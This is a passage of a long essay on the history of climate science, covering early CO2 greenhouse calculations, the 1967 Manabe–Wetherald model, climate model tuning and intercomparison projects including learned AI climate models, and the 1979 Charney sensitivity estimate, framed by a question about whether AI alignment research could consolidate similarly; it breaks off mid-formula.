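# How climate science reached agreement through shared models, intercomparison projects and assessments, and whether AI alignment could do the same

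## Why the climate could not be studied by experiment, and what researchers disagreed about

Climate science is the study of the long-run behaviour of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land, and of what changes it. Carbon dioxide (CO2) and the other greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation, or heat, on its way from the ground to space. John Tyndall identified several of these gases in his laboratory in 1859, and in 1896 a Swedish scientist calculated how much the Earth would warm if the CO2 in the air doubled. For the next fifty years, most scientists who considered the idea that more CO2 would warm the Earth thought it was wrong, and in the 1970s some researchers still expected pollution to cool the planet. Between the 1960s and the 2020s, the field came to agree on roughly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and on what caused the warming of recent decades, even though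 researchers could not run the one experiment that would have answered these questions directly.

### One planet, slow to respond

A controlled experiment on the climate would take two identical Earths. A researcher would double the CO2 on one, leave the other alone, and compare them some centuries later. We have only one Earth, and for that reason the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research, groups earth science with astronomy in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). Humanity is instead running an experiment with no control. In the 1950s the oceanographer Roger Revelle described it as a large-scale experiment on the planet that nobody could have run in the past or could repeat in the future, according to Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics, *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026).

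The lack of a control matters because the climate also varies by itself. Researchers call this internal variability, and the IPCC distinguishes it from changes forced by an outside cause. One example is El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. The planet lost energy during the El Niños of 2002–03 and 2009–10 and gained energy during the opposite phase, La Niña, in 2008–09. Longer swings are harder to interpret, such as the warming that thermometers showed from the 1880s to about 1940 and the slight cooling that followed into the 1970s. Researchers have no second Earth that would let them subtract the natural part of these changes, so they have to estimate it.

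Researchers would also have to wait a very long time for the full result of an experiment on the climate, because the surface cannot reach its final temperature while the ocean is still taking up heat. About 91% of the extra heat that the Earth has gained since 1971 has gone into the ocean and only about 1% has warmed the air, according to *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment. The IPCC also compared climate models, which are computer simulations of the climate, in runs that quadruple CO2 all at once. The ocean was still taking up heat after a hundred simulated years.

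Policymakers could not wait that long. Carbon dioxide stays in the air, so by the time the warming was obvious, most of the gas would already be there and some of the warming would still be to come. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) quotes Verner Suomi's foreword to a 1979 US expert report: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Anyone who wanted to estimate the warming before it happened had to calculate it.

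### Forcing, feedback and the basic sum

The calculation starts from the planet's energy budget. Sunlight brings energy in, and infrared radiation carries it out. In a steady climate the two balance. A radiative forcing is the change in that balance, in watts per square metre, that an outside change causes: more CO2, a brighter sun, a volcanic eruption. If the forcing is positive, the Earth gains energy and warms, and a warmer planet radiates more, until the budget balances again. Forster and colleagues write this as

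ΔN = ΔF + αΔT

where ΔF is the forcing, ΔT the change in average surface air temperature, and ΔN the imbalance that remains at any moment. The number α is the change in the balance for each degree of warming. It has to be negative, or the warming would never stop. When the climate has settled, ΔN is zero, and the warming is ΔF divided by the size of α.

They put ΔF at 3.93 watts per square metre for a doubling of CO2. Researchers talk about doublings rather than extra tonnes because each doubling adds about the same forcing whatever the starting level, although *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) points out that the forcing per doubling grows somewhat as CO2 accumulates.

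Now suppose that only temperature changes, and that it rises by the same amount at the ground and at every height above it. A surface at the Earth's average of 288 kelvin (15°C) emits about 5.4 watts per square metre more for each degree it warms. The atmosphere stops about 40% of surface radiation from escaping, so a little over 3 of those watts reach space, or 3.22 in a more detailed calculation. Dividing 3.93 by 3.22 gives a warming of about 1.2°C.

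There was never much room to argue about that division. The trouble is that other things do change, and some of them alter the energy balance in turn. These are feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds can go either way, since they reflect sunlight and also trap heat. In the units of α, a positive number here means that the feedback strengthens the warming:

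| Response to one degree of warming | Best estimate (W/m² per °C) | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Extra radiation from a uniformly warmer planet | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 |
| Water vapour, with the changed fall of temperature with height | +1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Less snow and ice | +0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 |

These values come from Forster and colleagues and sum to −1.15. With that total, the same 3.93 watts produces about 3.4°C of warming, nearly three times the figure without feedbacks. This eventual warming from doubled CO2 is called the equilibrium climate sensitivity, or climate sensitivity for short. It excludes the slow response of the ice sheets, which may take thousands of years.

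Because the calculation divides by a small remainder, a small change in that remainder changes the answer a lot. If the cloud term moves from one end of its range to the other and everything else in the table stays fixed, the estimated warming runs from 2.4°C to 6.2°C, extending much further above the central value than below it. Forster and colleagues get a narrower range, around a best estimate of 3°C, because they also use evidence from past climates and recorded warming. A modest disagreement about clouds can still produce a large disagreement about future warming, which is why most of the later argument was about feedbacks.

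### Arrhenius, Ångström, Callendar and Plass

Earlier scientists did not have this framework, and for decades they could not settle whether CO2 exerted any forcing at all. Svante Arrhenius published the 1896 calculation in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* because he wanted to explain the ice ages. He divided the globe into bands of latitude and the year into seasons, then used Samuel Langley's measurements of infrared absorption to calculate the new temperature in each band for a changed amount of CO2. He then included the water-vapour feedback by raising the water vapour to keep relative humidity constant and recalculating the temperatures by hand.

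Arrhenius calculated that doubling CO2 would cause a warming of about 5°C near the equator and 6°C at higher latitudes. Langley's data supported his results for two-thirds and one and a half times the existing CO2, but he extrapolated the figures for a doubling. He also noticed that temperature rises in nearly arithmetic progression when CO2 increases in geometric progression, so each doubling adds about the same amount of warming. Future warming was a side issue for him. At the time, burning coal added about a thousandth of the atmosphere's existing CO2 each year, and he thought a doubling might take three thousand years.

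In 1900 another Swede, Knut Ångström, raised the objection that discredited the idea. His assistant, a Herr Koch, sent infrared radiation through a 30-centimetre tube of CO2 and found that hardly any more got through when he cut the amount of gas by a third. Absorption by CO2 therefore seemed to be saturated, meaning that a trace of the gas blocked all the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs and adding more could make no difference. Water vapour also appeared to absorb in the same bands. This became the textbook view, and an official US Weather Bureau publication called the overlap with water vapour a "fatal blow" to the CO2 theory.

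Koch reported a change of at most 0.4%, where a modern calculation gives about 1%, but the argument would have been wrong even with a perfect measurement. Weart and Pierrehumbert (2007), in *A Saturated Gassy Argument*, trace the mistake to treating the atmosphere as a single sheet of glass rather than a stack of layers, each absorbing radiation from below and emitting its own up and down. Heat leaves the Earth from layers thin enough for radiation to pass through. Adding CO2 makes those layers more opaque, so the heat escapes from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The planet then takes in more energy than it sends out, and warms all the way down to the ground until the two balance again. This happens even if absorption near the surface is saturated.

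The claim of saturation was also factually wrong. At the low pressures of the upper air, the absorption band that had looked solid separates into narrow lines, and there is very little water vapour to fill the gaps between them. *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming* (2024) gives a compact modern account, in which more CO2 replaces emission from the surface with emission from the stratosphere over a certain range of frequencies.

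Arrhenius had given much of this argument in a long reply to Ångström, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it. The American physicist E. O. Hulburt recalculated the warming in 1931 and found about 4°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. He published in a physics journal that few meteorologists read.

Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied meteorology as a hobby, tried again in 1938. He compiled temperature records that showed warming and old CO2 measurements that showed a rise of about 10% in a century, and he argued that the rise in CO2 explained the warming. He estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the climate by 2°C. Meteorologists had some reason to distrust the CO2 data, since a reading could jump when the wind brought in smoke from a factory. They also objected that he had ignored convection, the heat that rising air carries upward, and that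 a moister atmosphere might form more clouds and cancel the warming. According to the AIP history, natural causes produced most of the warming up to 1940, so Callendar had not proved his case, although he was right to suspect CO2.

The solution came largely from military research. After the Second World War, weapons engineers needed to know how infrared radiation travels through the upper air, and new measurements showed the narrow absorption lines and the gaps between them. Gilbert Plass, a physicist who worked for those engineers and studied the climate in his spare time, used a digital computer in 1956 to follow the radiation layer by layer and point by point across the spectrum. He calculated 3–4°C of warming for a doubling of CO2, leaving out changes in water vapour and clouds. That is about three times the modern figure for a planet without feedbacks, but he showed that nobody could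 dismiss CO2 on spectroscopic grounds any more.

By the late 1950s, published estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide were 5–6°C, 4°C, 2°C and 3–4°C, and they differed in what they left out. Researchers had no agreed way to choose among them. In Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997), Weart judges that scientists learned almost nothing of value about the subject for more than fifty years after 1896. Hardly anyone was employed to study it. According to *Modelling and the Nation*, the climatological section of Britain's Meteorological Office before the 1940s consisted of data-gatherers and book-keepers who relied on some 5,000 amateur observers. Chemists and oceanographers who studied where carbon goes began to talk regularly with atmospheric scientists only in the 1960s.

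### Warming or cooling in the 1970s

Better data at first made the disagreement worse. Charles David Keeling's measurements in Antarctica and on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa showed by the early 1960s that CO2 was rising. But in 1963 J. Murray Mitchell, using records from nearly 200 weather stations, showed that the world had been cooling since the 1940s.

Aerosols, the fine particles of dust, smoke and sulphate that reflect sunlight, were one possible cause. At a symposium in Dallas in 1968, Reid Bryson showed a graph in which dust in the Caucasus rose along with Russian economic output, and argued that human dust could account for Mitchell's cooling. Mitchell, who was on the same panel, disagreed. He had calculated that there were too few particles, though he allowed that their effect might eventually exceed that of CO2. Three years later S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated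 that four times as much aerosol could be enough to start an ice age. Critics quickly found errors, and Schneider later helped to show that their paper had overstated the cooling and understated the warming from CO2. Other researchers concluded that aerosols would warm the planet. Researchers therefore disagreed about whether aerosols cooled or warmed the planet, and about how large the effects of aerosols and CO2 were.

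More papers from 1965 to 1979 pointed to warming than to cooling, although political writers have often claimed since that there was a consensus on cooling. Peterson and colleagues searched the archives of *Nature*, the American Meteorological Society and the journal library JSTOR for those years, followed up references, and sorted the papers by the direction of change each predicted or supported. They found 7 cooling papers, 20 neutral and 44 warming. Through 1983 the cooling papers were cited 325 times, the neutral ones 424 times and the warming ones 2,043 times. Rasool and Schneider's paper alone accounts for 144 of the 325.

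The survey shows there was no consensus on cooling, but it is weaker evidence of a consensus on warming. It counts any paper that estimates the effect of doubled CO2 as a warming paper, whether or not its author expected the climate to warm overall, and several respected climatologists were unconvinced. Helmut Landsberg wrote in 1970 that CO2 might at worst bring 2°C of warming over 400 years. A separate group of researchers, who were working out how the Earth's orbit controls the timing of ice ages, added to the confusion. They forecast that the ice would return, but only over thousands of years and only if humans did nothing to the atmosphere, and magazine readers could easily miss both qualifications.

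The researchers who emphasised aerosols were right that they cool the climate. Forster and colleagues estimate that aerosols exerted a forcing of about −1.1 watts per square metre between 1750 and 2019, offsetting more than a quarter of the +3.84 from greenhouse gases and the emissions that form them. By 1978, James Hansen and colleagues had checked their calculations against the cooling after a volcanic eruption in Bali and concluded that greenhouse warming had become larger than aerosol cooling.

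### What it means for a field to consolidate

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, described fields in something like this condition in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in his sense, is a piece of work so successful that others model their own on it. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools start from different foundations and collect different facts. Each school has to argue its case from the beginning because they share no standard for a good answer.

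Climate research fits the description only loosely. Researchers all accepted the physics of radiation, but they lacked a common way to combine it with convection, clouds and oceans. The climate model that Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published in 1967 began to supply one. Consolidation here means that scattered work of this kind becomes a field whose members share problems, tools, data and standards of evidence. It does not require unanimity. Climate scientists still argue about clouds, but they now argue about the same quantity and use the same units. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make trained machine-learning systems pursue what their developers and users intend, also has to reach conclusions about systems that nobody can yet observe. The question is whether it could consolidate by the same means.

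## The 1967 Manabe and Wetherald model, and how far physics makes climate models credible

In 1963 the meteorologist Fritz Möller recalculated the warming from doubled CO2 and let the air take up more water vapour as it warmed. His answer was so sensitive to small changes in his assumptions that he thought the CO2 theory of climate had become "very questionable", as Mitchell (2015) recounts in *Prof John Mitchell: How a 1967 Study Greatly Influenced Climate Change Science*. Like Callendar and Plass before him, Möller had balanced the energy budget at the ground and neglected convection. But the ground cannot get much hotter than the air just above it, because turbulence carries the excess heat away. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022) report in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* that widening the temperature difference between ground and air by one degree drives roughly ten times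 as much extra heat upward as the planet would lose to space if both warmed by a degree. The ground and lower atmosphere therefore warm together, and the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere sets their temperature.

Joseph Smagorinsky hired Syukuro Manabe into a group that planned to simulate the global atmosphere, and Manabe's first job was to write the part of the model that handles radiation. He tested it on a single column of air that represented the global average. That work led to Manabe and Wetherald's *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967), which gave the first physically sound estimate of climate sensitivity.

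### One column of air

The column runs from the ground up through the lower atmosphere, where the weather happens, and into the stratosphere above it. The researcher chooses the sunlight, the clouds, the ozone and the CO2. The computer then repeats a loop, which Kluft, Dacie and colleagues (2019), in *Re-Examining the First Climate Models*, set out when they rebuilt the calculation with modern radiation code:

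1. Calculate how much sunlight and infrared radiation each layer absorbs and emits, and warm or cool the layer accordingly.
2. Wherever the temperature now falls too steeply with height, move heat upward until it falls at an acceptable rate, without creating or destroying any energy. Manabe and Wetherald set the limit at 6.5°C per kilometre. This step is the convective adjustment.
3. Recalculate the water vapour in each layer from its new temperature.
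4. Go back to the first step, and stop when the temperatures no longer change. The column then emits as much energy as it absorbs.

Radiation alone would leave the ground too hot and the air above it unstable enough to overturn. The second step represents the effect of the storms and rising air that keep the ground cooler and the air more stable, without describing the storms themselves.

The third step needs an assumption about humidity. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air as a share of the most it could hold at that temperature. Manabe and Wetherald held it fixed, so warmer air contained more vapour. Holding the absolute amount fixed instead would fail when the climate cools, because cold air would contain more vapour than it can hold. That problem doesn't arise when the climate warms, but it would be strange if the rule changed at exactly today's temperature. They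 also had some evidence for their assumption, since relative humidity varies little between summer and winter even though temperature varies a great deal.

None of these ingredients was new. Hulburt had included convection but had only crude radiation data, Callendar and Plass had better radiation data, and Möller had included the water vapour. Manabe's 1964 paper with Robert Strickler had everything except fixed relative humidity. The 1967 paper was the first to combine them, and the extreme sensitivity Möller had found disappeared.

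| Warming for doubled CO2 (°C) | Absolute humidity fixed | Relative humidity fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1967, average cloud | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 1967, clear sky | 1.36 | 2.92 |
| Kluft and colleagues' recalculation, clear sky | 1.34 | 2.65 |

Water vapour roughly doubles the warming in every row. Doubling and halving CO2 also change the temperature by nearly the same amount. *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences diagram that accompanied Manabe's Nobel Prize, gives 2.36°C of warming when CO2 doubles from 300 to 600 parts per million and 2.28°C of cooling when it halves to 150.

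The clear-sky figure of 2.92°C is close to today's best estimate of 3°C partly by luck. As Jeevanjee and colleagues point out, the calculation left out the feedbacks from clouds and melting snow, which add warming, and errors in its treatment of radiation happened to make up for the omission. The result also depends on the fixed rate of 6.5°C per kilometre. When Kluft and colleagues let that rate change with temperature, as it does in moist tropical air, their estimate dropped from 2.65°C to 2.09°C. The finding that water vapour doubles the warming, however, has held up in several generations of much more detailed climate models.

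Doubling CO2 in the column warmed the lower atmosphere but also cooled the stratosphere, a result that nobody had set out to find. Convection does not reach the stratosphere, so each layer there has to balance its own radiation. It gains heat mainly when ozone absorbs sunlight and loses heat mainly when CO2 emits infrared radiation to space. Adding CO2 increases the emission and hardly changes the absorbed sunlight, so the layer cools until the two match again. A brighter sun would instead have warmed the air at every height. The Academy went too far when it concluded in its caption that Manabe had "confirmed" CO2 as the cause of the warming, because a calculation can only predict such a pattern. The prediction could have failed, though, and instruments have since recorded the cooling.

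### From a column to a globe

A single column has no winds, ocean currents or difference between the Arctic and the tropics. A global climate model covers the Earth with columns, divides them into boxes, and lets air move from one box to the next. The model has to conserve mass, energy and momentum. Air that leaves one box must arrive in another, along with the energy it carries, and the wind can change speed or direction only when something pushes on it, such as a difference in pressure. Together these laws give the equations of motion for a fluid on a rotating sphere. The computer solves them approximately for every box, in short time steps, for decades or centuries of simulated weather. Not every climate model conserves energy exactly.

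*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical grid box width of 25 to 300 kilometres. A thundercloud is much smaller than that, so the equations of motion cannot produce it. Modellers add a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of everything too small for the grid. One formula estimates the fraction of a box that clouds cover from the box's humidity and temperature. A more elaborate one represents a plume of warm, moist air that mixes with its surroundings as it rises from the surface. Modellers have to choose how fast the plume mixes, because it is an idealization whose average mixing rate nobody can measure.

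In 1969, Manabe and the oceanographer Kirk Bryan published the first calculation that joined a simulated atmosphere to a simulated ocean. Such coupled models were necessary because a model with prescribed sea temperatures cannot simulate how the sea will warm. They matured in the 1980s and 1990s.

The coupled models also drifted. Modellers had developed the atmosphere model using observed sea temperatures and the ocean model using observed winds. Once they joined the two, each passed slightly wrong amounts of heat and fresh water to the other, and the simulated climate moved away from the real one even when CO2 stayed constant. Modellers compensated with flux adjustment, which meant working out the error at each point of the sea surface and adding the opposite amount of heat or fresh water there throughout the simulation. This kept the present climate in place, but no physical process supplies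 the added heat. A modeller who kept the same correction in a simulation with doubled CO2 was also assuming that the errors would be the same in a warmer world, which was roughly what modellers were running the simulation to find out.

Many of the models in the first two phases of CMIP, the project that has compared the world's main climate models since 1995, relied on flux adjustment. By the third phase, which its organisers endorsed in 2003, most no longer needed it, according to Durack, Taylor and colleagues (2025) in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*. The models' atmosphere and ocean components had become good enough to stay close to the observed climate without adjustment.

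### What modellers tune

They do this partly from first principles and partly by tuning, which means choosing values for the uncertain numbers in the parameterizations so that the output matches selected observations. Tuning is needed because a shift of one watt per square metre in the planet's energy balance moves the average surface temperature of a coupled climate model by about 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by around 20 watts per square metre, and observers know that figure only to within several watts. A model with realistic clouds can therefore still settle at a temperature far from the observed one.

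One of these numbers scales the speed at which ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, there are fewer ice clouds, so the Earth absorbs more sunlight but also loses more infrared radiation to space. Several climate models use this formula, and their developers look for a value that brings both flows close to the observed 240 watts per square metre.

Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 of them reported adjusting parameters in this way. 70% of the centres called the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere a decisive target, and 26% said the same of global surface temperature. They most often adjusted the parameters for clouds and convection, followed by those for the reflectivity of snow and sea ice. All the centres thought tuning was justified to some degree, which is unsurprising because they were attending a workshop on tuning. However, two thirds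 of them objected to flux corrections, according to an account of the survey on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists.

In a climate model, the winds, the transport of heat and water, and the absorption of radiation by gases follow from physics that other fields have tested thoroughly. The amount of cloud, its brightness and the mixing inside it depend on numbers that modellers choose, within limits, to make the model's climate resemble the present one.

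Modellers disagree about whether they may also tune to the warming of the twentieth century: 35% of those surveyed rated it very important or decisive, and 30% would not consider it at all. The objection is easiest to see with some arithmetic. While the ocean is still absorbing heat, the warming is approximately

ΔT ≈ ΔF / (κ − α)

where ΔF is the forcing so far, α is the (negative) change in the energy balance per degree, as before, and κ is the heat that the deep ocean takes up per degree of surface warming. Suppose κ is 0.7. A climate model with a forcing of 1.7 watts per square metre and an α of −1.3 has warmed by 0.85°C. Another has stronger cooling from aerosols, so its total forcing is only 1.28, but its α is −0.8. It has also warmed by 0.85°C. The two match the historical record equally well. With Forster and colleagues' forcing for doubled CO2, however, the first will eventually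 warm by 3.0°C and the second by 4.9°C.

In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl found that, across a set of climate models, those with high sensitivity tended to have a smaller total forcing. That could mean that some developers had steered their models towards the observed warming, on purpose or without noticing, although there are other explanations and the pattern was less clear in the next generation of models. Hourdin and colleagues also describe a US climate model, GFDL-CM3, which warmed too little over the century because its aerosols brightened the clouds too much. After finishing the model, its developers found that they could get more realistic warming only by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size than observations support.

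If a group has tuned its model to the temperature record, the model's match to that record is weak evidence. Readers could seldom tell which groups had done this, because CMIP did not ask groups to describe their tuning in its fifth phase. Hourdin and colleagues wanted every group to do so in the sixth phase. They suspected that some groups had kept quiet for fear of helping people who dispute climate projections.

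### Even the radiation needed checking

The absorption of infrared radiation by gases should have been the most reliable physics in the models. In the early 1980s, a project called the Intercomparison of Radiation Codes used in Climate Models tested it by giving different groups' codes the same atmospheres. Even without clouds, the calculated infrared flows differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre. The forcing from a doubling of CO2 is about 4 watts per square metre, so Durack and colleagues are right to call these discrepancies enormous. Some of the error cancels when a researcher subtracts one simulation from another, so the warming estimates were not wrong in the same proportion. But several groups had coded what they thought was the same physics and got different answers, and comparing the codes could not show which was right.

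The participants concluded that they needed measurements and planned the Spectral Radiance Experiment to collect them. The US Department of Energy reused much of the experiment's design for the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement Program, which began in January 1989 and put instruments in the field for the long term.

Two of those instruments later allowed a direct test of CO2 forcing. Feldman, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *Observational determination of surface radiative forcing by CO2 from 2000 to 2010*, used spectrometers in Oklahoma and northern Alaska that point at the sky and measure the incoming infrared radiation at each wavelength. CO2 emits in known bands, so the researchers could isolate its contribution after accounting for the temperature and water vapour of the air overhead. They used about 8,300 measurements from Oklahoma and 3,300 from Alaska, according to Physics World.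 Over the decade, CO2 rose by 22 parts per million, and the radiation it sent down to the surface under clear skies rose by 0.2 watts per square metre at both sites, with an uncertainty of 0.06 at one and 0.07 at the other.

That agrees with the theoretical predictions. The signal is small, about a tenth of the trend in all the infrared radiation reaching the ground, and it was measured at two sites. It tests the forcing, not the feedbacks, so it doesn't show how much warming follows. But the instruments at both sites did record an effect of extra CO2 on the radiation, which Ångström had argued in 1900 was impossible.

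### Does physics permit extrapolation?

The usual argument for trusting a climate model about a world nobody has observed is that energy will still be conserved there and CO2 will still absorb at the same wavelengths. There is no such guarantee that a formula fitted to past weather will still hold. Until recently this argument was hard to test, because no purely statistical climate model was good enough for a fair comparison. Several are now good enough. Machine-learning systems trained on past weather can simulate decades of climate with as little as a thousandth of the computing that a conventional climate model needs, as Henn (2026) explains in *Introducing AIMIP*.

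AIMIP, the AI Model Intercomparison Project, tested these learned climate models under shared rules. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight models from six groups: the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA, Google Research, the ArchesWeather team and the universities of Washington and Maryland. Participants could train their models only on the years 1979 to 2014 of ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a continuous reconstruction of past weather made by fitting one weather model to all available observations. Each model then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 five times, with observed sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs, so the last ten years served as a test. The rules did not allow CO2 as an input because it rises so steadily that a learned climate model can use it to identify the year and memorise when each big El Niño happened.

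On average climate, most of the learned climate models came closer to ERA5 than GFDL-CM4, a conventional climate model included for comparison. The comparison slightly favoured the learned models, because they had trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 had not. They also reproduced most of the atmosphere's response to El Niño, but they had more trouble with warming. For the test that matters here, the organisers raised the temperature of the whole sea surface by 2°C and by 4°C, far outside the training data. Physics-based climate models broadly agree that the air over the sea then warms about as much as the water, and that the land warms more.

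| Learned climate model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the sea is 2 or 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (Google) | Close to observed | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM (Washington and NVIDIA) | Close to observed | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Close to observed | Warms, but no more than the sea |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 (Allen Institute) | Too little | Cools |
| cBottle-1.3 (NVIDIA) | Too little | Cools |
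| MD-1.5 (Maryland) | Too little | Cools |

Three climate models that simulate the recent past well thus cooled the continents when the oceans heated up. Their good fit to past averages gave no warning of this, but the ten test years did, because the same three models had underestimated the latest warming. With so few models, that could be a coincidence, but it suggests that testing a model even modestly outside its training data is more informative than finding a slightly better fit within it.

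It is less certain that physics made the difference. NeuralGCM solves the equations of motion and learns only the processes that a conventional climate model would parameterize, and it did well, as the usual argument would predict. But DLESyM, which is a neural network throughout, also did well. It may have been helped by training on the first year and a half of the test decade, and by the way its developers handled land. A learned climate model needs a value in the sea-temperature field even where there is land. DLESyM's developers filled these gaps from the neighbouring seas, so its continents received the extra 2 or 4°C as an input, whereas the ArchesWeather, cBottle and Maryland teams used a constant that did not change when the sea warmed. Gap-filling cannot be the whole explanation, though, because ACE2.1-ERA5 handles land much as NeuralGCM does and still cooled the land. ACE2.1-ERA5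 was probably also hurt by not being allowed CO2 as an input, since a similar version that had it followed the observed warming, although that version may only have learned that CO2 and temperature rise together.

There is also no known correct answer to check the warm-ocean results against. Henn and colleagues judge them against physics-based climate models, whose cloud formulas people tuned to the present climate. Conservation of energy limits how far such a model can go wrong, but it does not determine whether low cloud will increase or decrease as the climate warms. Climate models that all obey the same physical laws have disagreed about that for as long as anyone has compared them.

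## Climate sensitivity from the 1979 Charney report to today

In July 1979, nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to decide how far to trust climate models that disagreed about clouds and other things. The White House science office had asked the US National Academy of Sciences for an independent opinion on forecasts of CO2 warming, and the Academy's Climate Research Board recruited the group from outside its own membership. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the group. Its members included the oceanographers Henry Stommel and Carl Wunsch, and Bert Bolin, who later became the first chairman of the IPCC.

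In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), Charney, Arakawa and colleagues asked how the climate would respond if CO2 rose on a known schedule, and in particular how much it would eventually warm if CO2 doubled. They did not try to forecast how much coal and oil people would burn. They estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the climate by about 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C.

### Five simulations and some informed guesses

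The group worked from five global simulations, three from Manabe's team in Princeton and two from James Hansen's team at NASA. Only one had been published. The group read another in manuscript and a third in a research proposal, and heard about the other two privately. The group set aside a British simulation because its developers had fixed the sea temperatures in advance, which largely determined the surface warming the group wanted to estimate.

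| Simulation | Geography | Seasons | Clouds respond | Warming for doubled CO2 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | Idealised | No | No | About 3 |
| Manabe 2 | Idealised | No | Yes | About 3 |
| Manabe 3 | Realistic | Yes | No | About 2 |
| Hansen 1 | Realistic | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Hansen 2 | Realistic | No | Yes | 3.9 |

The average of the five is 3.1°C. Charney's group then tried to work out whether each simulation was likely to be too high or too low. In Hansen's model, rising cloudy air did not mix with the drier air around it, so it carried moisture too high and probably exaggerated the warming. Manabe's convective adjustment probably carried too little moisture upward. Hansen tested this by putting an adjustment like Manabe's into a version of his own model, and much less water vapour and cloud reached the upper levels. Errors in snow and ice affected the warming in the same directions.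 Snow and ice extended too far towards the equator in Hansen's first simulation, so their melting added too much warming, and not far enough in Manabe's first two, so it added too little.

The group therefore took 2°C, from Manabe's results, as a lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's two simulations, as an upper bound. They subtracted only 0.5°C from the lower bound because they had found no evidence that low and middle clouds would strongly damp the warming. They added 1°C to the upper bound because they knew less about high clouds. The result was 1.5 to 4.5°C, and they described the bounds behind it as "at best informed guesses".

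They also made a rough check that did not need a global simulation. They added up the feedbacks and got a net value of 1.7 ± 0.8 watts per square metre per degree. Dividing a forcing of 4 watts per square metre by this gives a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C, with a central value of 2.4°C. The match with the other range is a little less reassuring than it looks, because the width of both depended on the same people's judgement about clouds. They said that clouds were one of the weakest parts of the simulations, and that tuning a climate model to today's clouds would not guarantee that its simulated clouds responded correctly to more CO2.

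### The same numbers for 34 years

The IPCC repeated the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in its first report in 1990, with a best estimate of 2.5°C, and kept the range in 1995 and 2001. In 2007 it raised the lower end to 2°C and the best estimate to 3°C. In 2013 it moved the lower end back to 1.5°C and gave no best estimate, because different kinds of evidence pointed to different values. Charney's group never said how likely the true value was to lie inside their range, but by 2013 the IPCC put the probability for its own range at 66% or more.

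Some people who study how science works found this stability suspicious. In 1998 van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley argued, in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*, that the range served as an anchor. Climate research had changed a great deal since 1979, but in their account scientists had kept the numbers and adjusted what they meant by them. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, describes their case as an especially stable example of a boundary object, an idea that different groups can share even though each uses it in its own way. Van der Sluijs and his co-authors also saw a benefit in the concept's imprecision, which they thought helped make it resilient by letting scientists and policymakers with different concerns keep working together.

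A more damaging version of the charge is that researchers throw away results that fall outside the accepted range. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Sherwood, Webb and colleagues allow that developers may have dropped an otherwise plausible climate model because its sensitivity looked wrong, or chosen their aerosol forcing to match the recorded warming, as Kiehl's 2007 comparison had hinted.

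Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, gives the usual reply in an interview reposted by Skeptical Science. He thinks the uncertainty did shrink, because Charney's range was far too narrow for how little anyone knew in 1979, and later researchers had much better reasons for a similar range. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, add an institutional reason. The IPCC is not allowed to do new research, which limited how far its authors could combine estimates statistically. Estimates from recorded warming tended to be low and those from climate models and ancient climates tended to be high, so the authors settled for a range wide enough to include both.

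Both replies plausibly explain why the range stayed wide, but neither shows that 1.5°C and 4.5°C were the right limits. Researchers had to combine the evidence to find that out.

### Processes, thermometers and ice ages

Sherwood and 24 co-authors began to do this after a workshop in a German castle in 2015. They used three kinds of evidence: the physics of each feedback, the temperature record since the 1800s, and ancient climates. To combine them they used Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A researcher takes each possible value, multiplies its probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that value were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With α as before, the change in the planet's energy balance per degree of warming, their calculation is approximately

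p(α | all evidence) ∝ p(α | processes) × p(record | α) × p(ancient climates | α)

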